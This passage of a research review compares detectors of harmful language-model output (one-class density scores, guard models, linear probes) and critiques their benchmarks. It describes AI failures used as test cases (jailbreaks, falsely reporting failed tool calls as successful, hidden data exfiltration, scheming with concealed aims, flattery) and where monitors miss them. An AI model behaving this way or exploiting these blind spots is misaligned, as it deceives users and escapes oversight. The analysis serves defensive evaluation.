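On BeaverTails, which tests whether a response is harmful, three guard models beat the frozen features, one by more than seven points. On AEGIS 2.0, which tests prompts, the frozen features beat all three guards that have a published score. Part of these results may reflect training data rather than fine-tuning, because Khatri and colleagues trained a separate network on each benchmark's own training examples, an advantage a general-purpose guard may not have had. They copied the guards' scores from two earlier papers instead of rerunning the models.

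They conclude that safety information in the activations is linearly separable, but the success of a six-layer network doesn't show this, because such a network can also learn curved boundaries. The linear probes that Chen and colleagues trained are better evidence.

The BeaverTails result also suggests that the test used by Chen and colleagues was fairly easy. The network caught 81.4% of harmful items, and 84.1% of the items it flagged were harmful. If about half of the test items were harmful, its false-positive rate was roughly 15%. The linear probe on LLaMA3 caught 90.5% at a false-positive rate of 5%. The two studies used different versions of LLaMA, and the probe's figure averages BeaverTails with two other categories. But one clear difference is that the safe examples in BeaverTails come from the same collection as the harmful ones, with no maths or code to raise the average.

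Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect of fine-tuning in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They collected 41,944 responses from seven language models to about 6,000 prompts, and a language-model judge labelled a response harmful if it complied with a malicious request. Only 3.7% were labelled harmful. They tested five detectors before and after fine-tuning, on the same held-out responses.

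The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where precision is the share of flags that are correct. Random guessing scores about 0.036 on this test set, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | AUPRC before fine-tuning | AUPRC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.252 | 0.885 |
| LAYA | 0.099 | 0.706 |
| WildGuard | 0.615 | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa prompt-injection detector | 0.076 | 0.683 |
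| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.357 | 0.646 |

The gains are partly due to a mismatch between the detectors' original task and this one. Several of the detectors were built to recognise malicious prompts, and in this dataset prompt and response labels agreed only about half the time. Fine-tuning taught the detectors the new definition of harm. A classifier trained on their frozen features would have learned this definition too, but Mishra and colleagues did not include one, so their results don't show how much of the improvement required changing the representation.

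After fine-tuning, four of the five detectors still relied on the prompt. With the response withheld, their AUPRC was 0.38 to 0.51, well above chance, so the prompt alone partly predicted whether the output was harmful. Llama Guard's AUPRC fell to 0.052, close to chance, which suggests that it had learned to judge the response itself.

At its chosen threshold, the fine-tuned Llama Guard caught 87.6% of harmful responses and flagged about 1.1% of safe ones, and 75% of its flags were correct. If Chen and colleagues' LLaMA3 detectors kept their 5% false-positive rates on a set of responses with the same share of harmful ones, about 40% of the linear probe's flags would be correct, and about 25% of the one-class detector's. These studies used different responses and definitions of harm, so the figures illustrate the practical effect of false alarms but can't be used to rank the three detectors.

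A direct test would score the same responses with a one-class detector, a classifier on frozen features and a fine-tuned encoder. Feng and colleagues come close to this by comparing one-class scores with a fine-tuned guard model, but they focus on failures outside the guard's training data. Their results therefore help show how well each detector handles new kinds of harm, but not how much fine-tuning helps with the kinds already in the training data.

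## Why do some one-class detectors report near-perfect scores on harmful text?

The near-perfect scores come mostly from tests in which the safe and harmful texts differ in much more than harmfulness. The strongest results are from T3 (Trust The Typical; Ganguly et al., ICLR 2026), which trains only on safe text. It separated instructions for an assistant from offensive social media posts with an AUROC of 0.994, but its AUROC was as low as 0.58 when the harmful texts were also requests to an assistant. Two of its four measures also depend on the other texts in the test batch, so its scores may not hold for a filter that checks answers one at a time.

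### Twelve numbers for each text

T3 adapts an image method that some of the same researchers introduced in *Forte* (2024). It starts with a reference set of safe texts, and three frozen encoders embed each one. Around each reference text it draws a ball that reaches to the $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference texts. It also draws a ball around each new text, but this one reaches to the $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch of new texts. Four measures then describe how a new text fits in:

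- Precision is 1 if the new text lies inside any reference ball, and 0 if it doesn't.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new text, divided by $k$ times the number of reference texts.
- Recall is the share of reference texts that lie inside the new text's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference text, and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the embeddings have one coordinate, $k$ is 1, and the reference texts lie at 1, 2, 4 and 7. Their balls have radii of 1, 1, 2 and 3. A new text at 5 is inside the balls around 4 and 7, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/4 = 0.5. If the rest of the batch lies at 2.5 and 9, the new text's own ball has a radius of 2.5 and contains the reference texts at 4 and 7, so its recall is 0.5 and its coverage is 1. If the batch also includes a text at 5.5, that radius shrinks to 0.5, and recall and coverage both drop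 to 0, although neither the text at 5 nor the reference set has changed.

T3 computes four measures with each of three encoders, which gives twelve numbers per text. Ganguly and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM to these numbers for safe texts, and T3 flags a new text if its twelve numbers are unusual. Fitting a density in 12 dimensions takes far less data than fitting one in 3,072, and T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with only 1,000 safe examples. But the method doesn't remove the dilution problem, because the distances that define the balls still add up differences in every direction of the embedding.

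### What the theorems prove

The theorems describe averages over whole collections. If $n$ new texts come from the same distribution as the $m$ reference texts, mean recall is $k/n$, mean density is $1/m$, and mean precision approaches 1 as the reference set grows. If a share $\alpha$ of harmful text lies where safe text never occurs, mean precision for harmful text approaches $1-\alpha$ instead.

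The harder case is harmful text that occupies the same region as safe text but with a different density. Let $r(y)$ be the density of safe text at $y$ divided by that of harmful text, and let $\lambda$ be the limit of $m/n$. Ganguly and colleagues give the average coverage of a harmful collection as $1 - \mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda k r(y)}]$. This formula treats the amount of probability inside a ball as fixed, but with a fixed $k$ it varies from text to text however large the samples are. Allowing for that variation gives

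$$\text{average coverage} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{harmful}}\!\left[\frac{1}{(1+\lambda r(y))^{k}}\right]$$

The correction doesn't affect the conclusion. Coverage is still highest when the two distributions are identical, and lower whenever they differ.

A lower average can reveal very little about any one text. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 1$, and that safe text is half as dense as harmful text around half of the harmful texts and 1.5 times as dense around the rest. Average coverage is then 0.47 for the harmful collection and 0.50 for a safe one. With 10,000 texts in each collection, the difference would be obvious. But a single text has a coverage of either 0 or 1, and coverage alone would separate harmful texts from safe ones with an AUROC of only 0.52. The theorems therefore show that T3's measures can distinguish two collections, but not how well they work on a single answer.

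### The results and what the error rate means

The main tests used a reference set of about 40,000 safe prompts from instruction collections such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. In the headline results, the detector had an FPR95 of 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on the Davidson dataset, both collections of social media posts. The baseline that Ganguly and colleagues call the best had 75.2% and 61.7%.

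T3's FPR95 is defined as a share of safe prompts, as is usual for harm detection, but the reported figures don't fit this definition. One test used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, and T3's reported rate was 22.17%. This matches 133 out of 600, but no whole number out of 1,500 gives that percentage when rounded. Another test used 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, and the rate was 4.35%, or 2 out of 46. The published rates appear to be the share of harmful texts that T3 missed when it flagged 5% of safe ones.

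On that reading, T3 is still impressive. It caught 98% of the OffensEval posts at a 5% false-positive rate, a much larger share than Chen and colleagues' best one-class detectors caught in their tests. But the claimed reduction of up to 40 times in false alarms is a reduction in missed harm.

The headline comparison is against DuoGuard, a guard model that was also not the strongest baseline by this measure. The table shows the share of harmful texts each method missed, under the same interpretation as above. Here, T3 uses its one-class SVM, PolyGuard is another guard model, and Perspective API is a commercial service that scores text for toxicity.

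| Harmful texts | T3 | DuoGuard | PolyGuard | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 67.4% | 54.5% | 14.1% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 10.7% |
| HASOC | 18.6% | 82.3% | 52.1% | 40.6% |
| HatEval | 4.1% | 81.2% | 25.9% | 40.7% |
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 75.2% | 53.2% | 51.7% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7% | 91.1% | 53.8% | 51.1% |

T3 missed the fewest harmful texts on five of the six datasets, and Perspective API did slightly better on Civil Comments. On the Davidson dataset, T3's miss rate was about an eighteenth of DuoGuard's but only a third of Perspective API's.

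These results depend heavily on the encoders. In a separate test with larger embedding models (four and eight billion parameters), T3's miss rate on OffensEval rose twentyfold, from 2.0% to about 40%. Ganguly and colleagues present that test as evidence that T3's method matters more than its encoders, because the other detectors did even worse, but the size of the increase suggests that the encoders matter a great deal too.

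### Harmful posts and safe instructions

The safe test texts in these comparisons came from the same instruction collections as the reference set, while the harmful ones came from the benchmarks. An instruction to an assistant and an angry post differ in length, spelling, punctuation, audience and purpose. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly by telling posts from instructions, without detecting harm.

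Style alone can produce scores this high. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a version of the Mahalanobis distance to separate human answers from language models' answers to the same questions, which kept the subject constant. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.969 on answers from GPT-5.4 and 0.951 on those from GPT-5.4 mini. They did not test it on harmful text, and it isn't purely one-class, because its last step trains a classifier on the distances with labels for both classes. But the distance depends only on a statistical model of the human answers, and it varies strongly with whether a person or a language model wrote the text.

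*Forte* makes a similar point about its own results. Its method easily separated collections of medical scans, which the paper interprets as a sign of batch effects (technical differences between datasets that are unrelated to the patients) and of a need to make the data more uniform. The same caution seems appropriate for text.

A simple control would be to score the posts in OffensEval, HatEval and the Davidson dataset that annotators did not consider offensive or hateful. If T3 passed most of these, it would be detecting something close to harm, but if it flagged them as often as the offensive ones, it would be detecting social media posts whether or not they were harmful.

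T3 had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on harmful prompts about computer code and human resources, although it was trained only on general-purpose prompts. Ganguly and colleagues call this near-perfect transfer. However, the safe texts in the test were still general instructions, so a detector that flagged every question about human resources would have scored just as well. T3 may well have been detecting unfamiliar subjects here too, since Chen and colleagues' detector often flagged safe texts on such subjects.

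T3 with the one-class SVM also scored almost equally in all 14 languages of a toxic-prompt benchmark, with AUROCs from 0.977 to 0.982. DuoGuard did better in English, German, French, Spanish and Chinese but fell to 0.825 in Russian. Ganguly and colleagues infer that harm has the same geometric signature in every language. The shared signature may instead come from the benchmark, or simply from its unfamiliar wording. Testing harmless prompts in each of the 14 languages would help to distinguish these explanations.

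T3's results were much weaker when the harmful texts were requests to an assistant. The table gives AUROCs on six benchmarks of attacks and harmful requests. The last two columns are for simpler one-class scores that use embeddings from a single encoder.

| Harmful texts | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM | OpenAI moderation service | Nearest-neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
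| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

OpenAI's service beat both versions of T3 on four of the six. The two distances often scored far below chance, meaning they rated harmful requests as more typical than safe ones. Density models made a similar error when they rated house numbers as more typical than their own training images. A short, plain request for something dangerous may well lie closer to the centre of a varied collection than many of the safe prompts.

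### The rest of the batch as a clue

T3's score on AdvBench is puzzling because both distances scored below chance there. If AdvBench prompts lie unusually close to safe ones, precision and density should not flag them either. T3's score would then probably come from recall and coverage, the two measures that depend on the batch, although using three encoders may also contribute.

An ablation by Ganguly and colleagues supports this explanation. Across four test sets, T3 missed 21% to 35% of harmful texts when it used only precision and density, but 0.1% to 4% when it used only recall and coverage. Adding precision and density to recall and coverage improved the results only slightly. Most of T3's accuracy therefore came from recall and coverage, which use neighbours in the test batch.

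Those measures can use the batch because harmful texts from one benchmark tend to resemble each other. Each has close neighbours in the batch, so its ball is small and unlikely to contain a reference text. In effect, T3 uses the batch to locate where harmful text is common, without any labels. This is a version of comparing live answers with vetted ones, and it has the same weakness when harm is rare.

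A rough calculation shows how quickly the clue weakens. Suppose the batch and the reference set are the same size and $k = 1$. Suppose also that harmful text is ten times as dense as safe text where harmful texts lie, and practically absent where safe texts lie.

| Share of the batch that is harmful | Average coverage, harmful text | Average coverage, safe text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.67 |
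| 10% | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.50 |

A conference poster by Ganguly and colleagues describes how the measures for test texts were calculated on a "mixture distribution", which suggests that safe and harmful texts were in the same batch. If they were also mixed in the test with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, 29% of the batch was harmful. Harmful answers might make up only one in a thousand from the law firm's assistant, and recall and coverage would then hardly distinguish a leak from a safe answer.

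Deployment also changes the size of the batch. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, software that runs language models for many users at once, so that it can stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it. In their trial, T3 had 1,000 reference texts and checked unfinished answers in batches of 32. The detector was probably fitted using batches of 500, half the reference set. Since recall averages $k/n$ for safe text, it would be about 16 times as high in a batch of 32 as in a batch of 500. Unless the software corrects for this, ordinary answers would have unusually high recall. The trial measured T3's speed but not whether its decisions were right. T3 added 1.5% to the time needed for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

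One remedy would be to give T3 a fixed background batch of safe texts and add each new answer to it separately. An answer's score would then not depend on what other users were asking, and T3 would be fully a one-class detector. Repeating the benchmarks this way would show how much of its accuracy remains.

### Tests with more similar safe and harmful text

Ganguly and colleagues took only the harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, which also contains safe ones, and used their usual instructions as the safe half. The safe and harmful prompts therefore still came from different sources. They also counted a prompt as harmful if it was either labelled harmful or marked as adversarial. A harmless request written to look like an attack would therefore count as harmful, and a guard model that correctly passed it would be scored as wrong. On the human-labelled part of the collection, T3 with the one-class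 SVM had an AUROC of 0.888, and PolyGuard had 0.784. T3 missed 37% of the prompts counted as harmful.

The best evidence for T3 comes from a test in which OR-Bench supplied both the 1,500 safe prompts and the 600 toxic ones. The two sets touch on the same sensitive subjects.

| Detector | AUROC | Toxic prompts missed at about 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| T3, one-class SVM | 0.934 | 25.2% |
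| DuoGuard | 0.931 | 43.5% |
| T3, Gaussian mixture | 0.911 | 22.2% |
| PolyGuard | 0.872 | 53.2% |
| Gaussian mixture on embeddings | 0.753 | 68.8% |

Llama Guard is missing from the table because it gave only a few distinct scores and had no threshold that flagged close to 5% of the safe prompts. Its published results imply that it flagged 7.1% of the safe prompts and missed 14.8% of the toxic ones. T3 with the Gaussian mixture flagged 5% and missed 22.2%, so neither is clearly better.

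These are good results for a detector with no toxic training examples, but T3 had an advantage over the guard models. For this test, Ganguly and colleagues replaced the usual reference set with 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench itself, so T3, unlike the guard models, had learned from safe text on the same sensitive subjects as the test. The privacy detector of Zafar and colleagues similarly improved after training on borderline-safe text. T3 may also have benefited from the many toxic prompts in the batch. Ganguly and colleagues present the test as a measure of over-refusal, but the share of safe prompts that T3 flagged was apparently fixed at 5%, so the test doesn't measure how many it would refuse at a stricter setting.

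T3 also did well against attacks that disguise a harmful request as a student's question, missing only 2 of 46, with an AUROC of 0.98. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the harmful intent still leaves unusual patterns in the wording. The disguise could also leave such patterns, since all 46 prompts were rewritten with the same method, while the safe prompts came from Dolly. Applying that method to harmless requests would show whether T3 detects the intent or the disguise.

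T3 failed when Ganguly and colleagues took both safe and harmful responses from one dataset, Anthropic's hh-rlhf. It contains pairs of assistant responses to the same conversation, with a label for the one a person preferred. The researchers treated the preferred responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and no detector did much better than chance. They blame the preferred responses, many of which contain profanity, and conclude that T3 needs a carefully chosen reference set. Yet an appendix lists hh-rlhf as one of the four sources of the main reference set. The test is also unfair because people reject responses for being unhelpful as well as harmful. But it is the only comparison that held source, subject and format constant.

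None of these tests shows how T3 would handle privacy leaks. Zafar and colleagues built on T3's approach and used the same three encoders, but they describe fitting their models to the embeddings, not to the twelve measures. On OR-Bench, the twelve measures did far better than a Gaussian mixture fitted directly to embeddings. Their first detector collapsed on borderline-safe text, which is therefore a reason to test T3 on the same text, but not evidence that T3 would fail.

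## What happens when the harm is of a kind absent from training?

Both types of detector miss most harm of a kind absent from training. In the most direct test so far, a guard model caught 90.8% of the kind of harm it had trained on, but an average of 31.3% across seven kinds it had not trained on. Adding two density-based scores raised that average to 39.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from harms that the guard model already partly recognised, and three kinds stayed almost undetected. Classifiers do miss kinds of harm they haven't trained on, which is the main argument for one-class detection, but one-class detection helps less than that argument implies.

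### A benchmark that withholds seven kinds of harm

Existing guard models are hard to test this way because their developers have trained them on so many harms that few are new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow collection of 85,164 conversations. The prompts came from hh-rlhf. A language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful each response was. The test, called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), adds seven failures that the training collection leaves out:

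- jailbreaks, in which a user gets round the assistant's safety training
- false claims about tools, such as telling the user that a failed action succeeded
- hidden tool use, such as sending the user's data to someone else without saying so
- computer code with security holes
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful aim and a plan to conceal it
- extreme flattery
- controlling advice that subtly steers the user towards harm.

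A language-model judge searched samples of the guard's training data for each failure. It flagged 7.8% of conversations for controlling advice and less than 3% for each of the other failures. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the judge's mistakes.

Every detector uses a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of harmful conversations caught by detectors built on Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model.

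| Kind of harm | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
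| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen harms | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both scores. But these averages cover all eight rows, including those for harm seen in training, so they overstate how well the detectors handle new kinds.

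Random flagging at this threshold would catch 1% of harmful conversations. The guard model caught a smaller share of those with insecure code or false claims about tools, which means it rated them as safer than ordinary safe conversations. Feng and colleagues attribute the result for tools to the training data, where every function call succeeds and is labeled safe, so the guard learns that function calls are safe.

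### How the scores combine

Feng and colleagues multiply the unfamiliarity score by a weight $\lambda$ and add the result to the guard model's score:

$$s(x) = g(x) + \lambda\, u(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the guard's score before it is converted to a probability, and $u(x)$ is the perplexity, the Mahalanobis distance, or the average of the two after rescaling. The weight $\lambda$ has to account for the difference in scale, since typical Mahalanobis distances run from 50 to 100 and the guard's scores are much smaller.

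Feng and colleagues give the unfamiliarity score as much influence as they can by choosing the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't reduce the share of familiar harm caught at a 1% false-positive rate. They don't tune $\lambda$ on the seven unseen harms because that would defeat the purpose of the test. The rule still needs labelled harmful examples, but only of familiar kinds.

The Mahalanobis score also depends on labelled harm. Its Gaussian describes only safe conversations, but the activations come from the guard model, which was trained on both classes. When Feng and colleagues used activations from the original Gemma model instead, the average for unseen harm was at most 32.7%, barely above the guard alone. Most of the gain from the Mahalanobis distance therefore required activations from a model trained on labelled harm.

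MOOD reports what perplexity and Mahalanobis distance add to the guard model but not how either performs alone, so it can't show whether a purely one-class detector would beat the guard model on unseen harm.

How much the Mahalanobis distance adds also depends on the threshold. In a separate comparison, whose figures at 1% differ slightly from the main ones, it raised the published eight-row average by 1.2 points at a 0.5% false-positive rate and by 12.2 points at 2%. The safe test set has 2,160 conversations, so the 0.5% threshold depends on the 11 or so highest-scoring ones, and small differences at that level may be noise.

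### Why three failures stay hidden

Perplexity averages over every token, so a short anomaly in a long conversation barely changes it. Suppose that safe conversations have an average negative log-probability of 2.0 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between conversations. In a conversation of 400 tokens, ten tokens that are each 4 above the average raise it by 0.1, or a third of a standard deviation. If 200 tokens of flattery are each 1 above the average, they raise it by 0.5, or about 1.7 standard deviations. When Feng and colleagues coloured individual tokens by perplexity, they found many surprising tokens in flattering responses and very few in false claims about tools. A leak in the law firm's assistant would probably resemble the false claims, since a client's age and occupation take up only a few words of an otherwise ordinary answer.

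To understand the Mahalanobis distance, they plotted the guard's activations along their main directions of variation, using a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Familiar conversations fell mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Flattery and controlling advice fell near the same line, so they didn't look especially unfamiliar. The conversations about tools and the insecure code lay far from it, and adding the Mahalanobis distance produced the largest relative improvement on these sets.

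Relative improvement is misleading here because the starting points were low. On insecure code, the share that model caught rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, which is an infinite relative gain, but the model still missed nearly 97%. On jailbreaks, the share rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

The combined score still passes conversations that look very unusual in the plot, perhaps partly because a confident "safe" from the guard can cancel a large distance in the weighted sum. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a threshold of 6, a conversation with a guard score of −8 and a distance of 130 has a combined score of 5 and passes, while one with a guard score of 1 and a distance of 70 scores 8 and gets flagged. Feng and colleagues describe their aim as flagging a conversation if it looks either unsafe or unfamiliar. Two separate thresholds would do that more directly, although they would have to share the 1% allowance for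 false alarms. Comparing the two rules on MOOD would show how many of the missed failures result from using the sum.

### False alarms on harmless Swahili

Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure how often the added scores flag harmless but unfamiliar text. The table compares each added score's rate of these false alarms with its benefit, again for Gemma 2 9B.

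| Score added to the guard model | Average for seven unseen harms | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| A prompted model's stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| Perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 39.2% | 97.8% |

With the Mahalanobis distance added, the detector flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations but only 1.8% of conversations with insecure code. Unfamiliarity was evidently a poor indicator of harm in this case. Chen and colleagues' one-class scores had a similar problem with safe text on new subjects.

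The remedy was cheap. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the examples that define the Gaussian, the share flagged fell to 7.6%, and the average for harmful conversations stayed the same. It may seem odd that 20 examples could matter among tens of thousands, but a covariance matrix is very sensitive to distant points. If a share $\epsilon$ of the training examples lies a distance $\Delta$ away in a direction where the variance was $v$, the new variance is about $v + \epsilon\Delta^2$. That direction's contribution to the squared Mahalanobis distance falls from

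$$\frac{\Delta^2}{v} \quad\text{to about}\quad \frac{\Delta^2}{v + \epsilon\Delta^2}$$

With $v = 1$, $\Delta = 200$ and 20 examples among 40,000, the contribution drops from 40,000 to about 1,900.

By the same arithmetic, a harmful Swahili conversation would also look much less unusual after the repair, and the guard model would have to recognise it unaided. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili, so it can't show whether the guard would. The repair also works for only one kind of unfamiliar text at a time. Someone has to notice each new group of false alarms, check that the conversations are harmless and add them.

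### More kinds of harm or a larger model?

An operator could also train the guard on a wider range of harms and hope that it generalises. Feng and colleagues tested this on each of the seven withheld failures by adding the other six to the training data. For comparison, they trained separate guards with one added failure each, and counted a harmful conversation as caught if any of the six guards trained on the other failures flagged it.

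| Unseen harm | Original guard | Any of six guards | One guard with six added harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

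The single guard did clearly better than the six separate ones only on scheming and hidden tool use. Resemblances between pairs of failures could alone explain its gains elsewhere, so Feng and colleagues conclude that variety doesn't reliably improve generalisation.

That comparison puts the single guard at a disadvantage, because each of the six separate guards has its own 1% false-alarm rate. Together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the single guard flags 1%. The single guard's average is also 51.8%, above the 39.2% that the original guard reached with both density scores. Part of this advantage comes from the two tool-related failures, which resemble each other. Without them, the averages are 58.3% for the single guard and 54.3% for the original guard with density scores. On this evidence, when an operator can get labelled examples of other harms, they help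 at least as much as a measure of unfamiliarity.

However, some of that gain might be another form of false alarm. The added data contain only harmful conversations, and the false-positive rate is measured only on familiar safe ones. If a guard had become more likely to flag any visible chain of reasoning, it would look better at detecting scheming, and its measured false-positive rate would not rise.

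Larger models helped less consistently. These are averages over the seven unseen harms:

| Model | Guard alone | With both density scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% |

Feng and colleagues claim that adding density scores to a small guard beats using a guard 20 times larger. This is true of Qwen, where the smallest combined detector slightly outperforms the largest guard, but not of Gemma, where it trails by more than five points. On the largest Gemma model, the two scores added almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suspect that this model needed different training settings. Alternatively, the rule for choosing $\lambda$ may have given the density scores very little weight, which would explain why the results for each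 harm hardly changed.

An ensemble of five guards didn't help either. It averaged 29.5% on Gemma 2 9B, slightly less than a single guard, because all five tended to make the same mistakes.

### Probes that learn phrasing

Linear probes and similar classifiers on frozen activations can fail on kinds of harm that were in their training data if the new examples come from a different source. Most of the evidence comes from prompts rather than outputs. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained support vector machines on the activations of seven language models to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections.

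To test what the classifiers had learned, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous content of harmful requests with innocent content but kept the grammar. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of the results. When GPT-4o reworded some of these harmless requests, the share flagged fell to 0% to 17%. The classifiers had evidently responded to how people phrase harmful requests. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

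This is the style confound again. The harmful and harmless training examples came from different datasets, so phrasing predicted the label. The models themselves did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a request was safe. The three models tested this way answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The failure therefore lay in what the classifiers extracted from the activations, at least on these well-known benchmarks.

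The near-zero catch rates may exaggerate the failure, because they were measured at a fixed threshold and reported without AUROCs. A probe could rank harmful requests above harmless ones in a new dataset and still place them all below the old threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports AUROCs, which suggest a milder failure. Probes trained on one set of prompts scored 0.67 to 0.84 on an independently written set, compared with 0.64 for a classifier given only the words. The gap was larger on the original set, where the probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 and the word-only classifier scored 0.73. The probes had learned something beyond vocabulary, but part of it didn't transfer. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the new set's harmless but alarming prompts.

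*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests a harder distinction, between harmful requests and legitimate ones about the same material. In the paper, a probe could score a harmful request above its harmless partner even though the two classes' scores overlapped across pairs. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests score 2 and 1 in one pair and 5 and 4 in another, the probe ranks both pairs correctly. But any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless one that scored 4.

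### Detectors on another dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured more systematically how much a classifier's performance drops on data from a new source. He collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and, for each dataset, trained a linear probe on the other 17 and tested it on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary testing to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

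Most of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well in ordinary tests by recognising the dataset. A classifier identified the source of a prompt from its activations with 89% accuracy. But dataset recognition can't fully explain the accuracy gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both classes. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data and removing the directions that identified datasets, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

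Fomin found that a Mahalanobis detector was 5.8 points less accurate than the probe when the test dataset was new. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, whereas the probe, at a similar false-positive rate, caught 64.7% and 59.5%. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) likewise found that Llama Guard caught 72% of a set of unsafe requests in plain English but only 12% to 50% when the same requests took unfamiliar forms. Their own Mahalanobis detector did far better on unfamiliar attacks, but its training included example attacks as outliers (outlier exposure), so the result doesn't show how well a detector trained only on safe text would do.

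*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) contains the comparison closest to the dual-density question. Qiu and Li fine-tuned an encoder on labelled data from one dataset, then compared two ways of using it. One was a linear classifier. The other grouped the harmful and harmless examples into clusters and gave each new text the label of its nearest cluster centre. They tested all 12 transfers from one dataset to another among four datasets.

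| Average over 12 transfers | Classifier | Nearest centres |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| AUROC | 0.764 | 0.769 |
| Safe texts flagged | 47.3% | 32.6% |
| Harmful texts missed | 16.7% | 26.1% |

When training and test examples came from the same dataset, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.99. Moving to a new dataset therefore affected AUROC much more than the choice between the two methods did. The cluster centres produced fewer false alarms but missed more harm, mostly because of a difference in threshold. Two of the transfers were easier than they should have been because the source and target shared some prompts. Without them, the AUROCs are 0.722 and 0.728.

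Differences in how the datasets define harm could explain some of the loss. In one dataset, each label applies to a question together with its answer, while in the others it applies only to the user's prompt. The classifier transferred worst, with an AUROC of 0.595, from one of the prompt datasets to the question-and-answer dataset.

Changing which activations the probe reads may partly help. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that asking a model to classify an input before recording its activations makes harmful and harmless inputs easier to separate across datasets. This works even when the labels are meaningless, so the act of classifying seems to matter more than the stated criterion.

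### When is it worth combining them?

The guard model misses harm that resembles examples labelled safe in its training data, and the density scores miss harm that occupies a small part of an otherwise ordinary conversation. Combining them helps only with harm that at least one of them detects. Neither detected false claims about tools, and both might also miss a subtle privacy leak.

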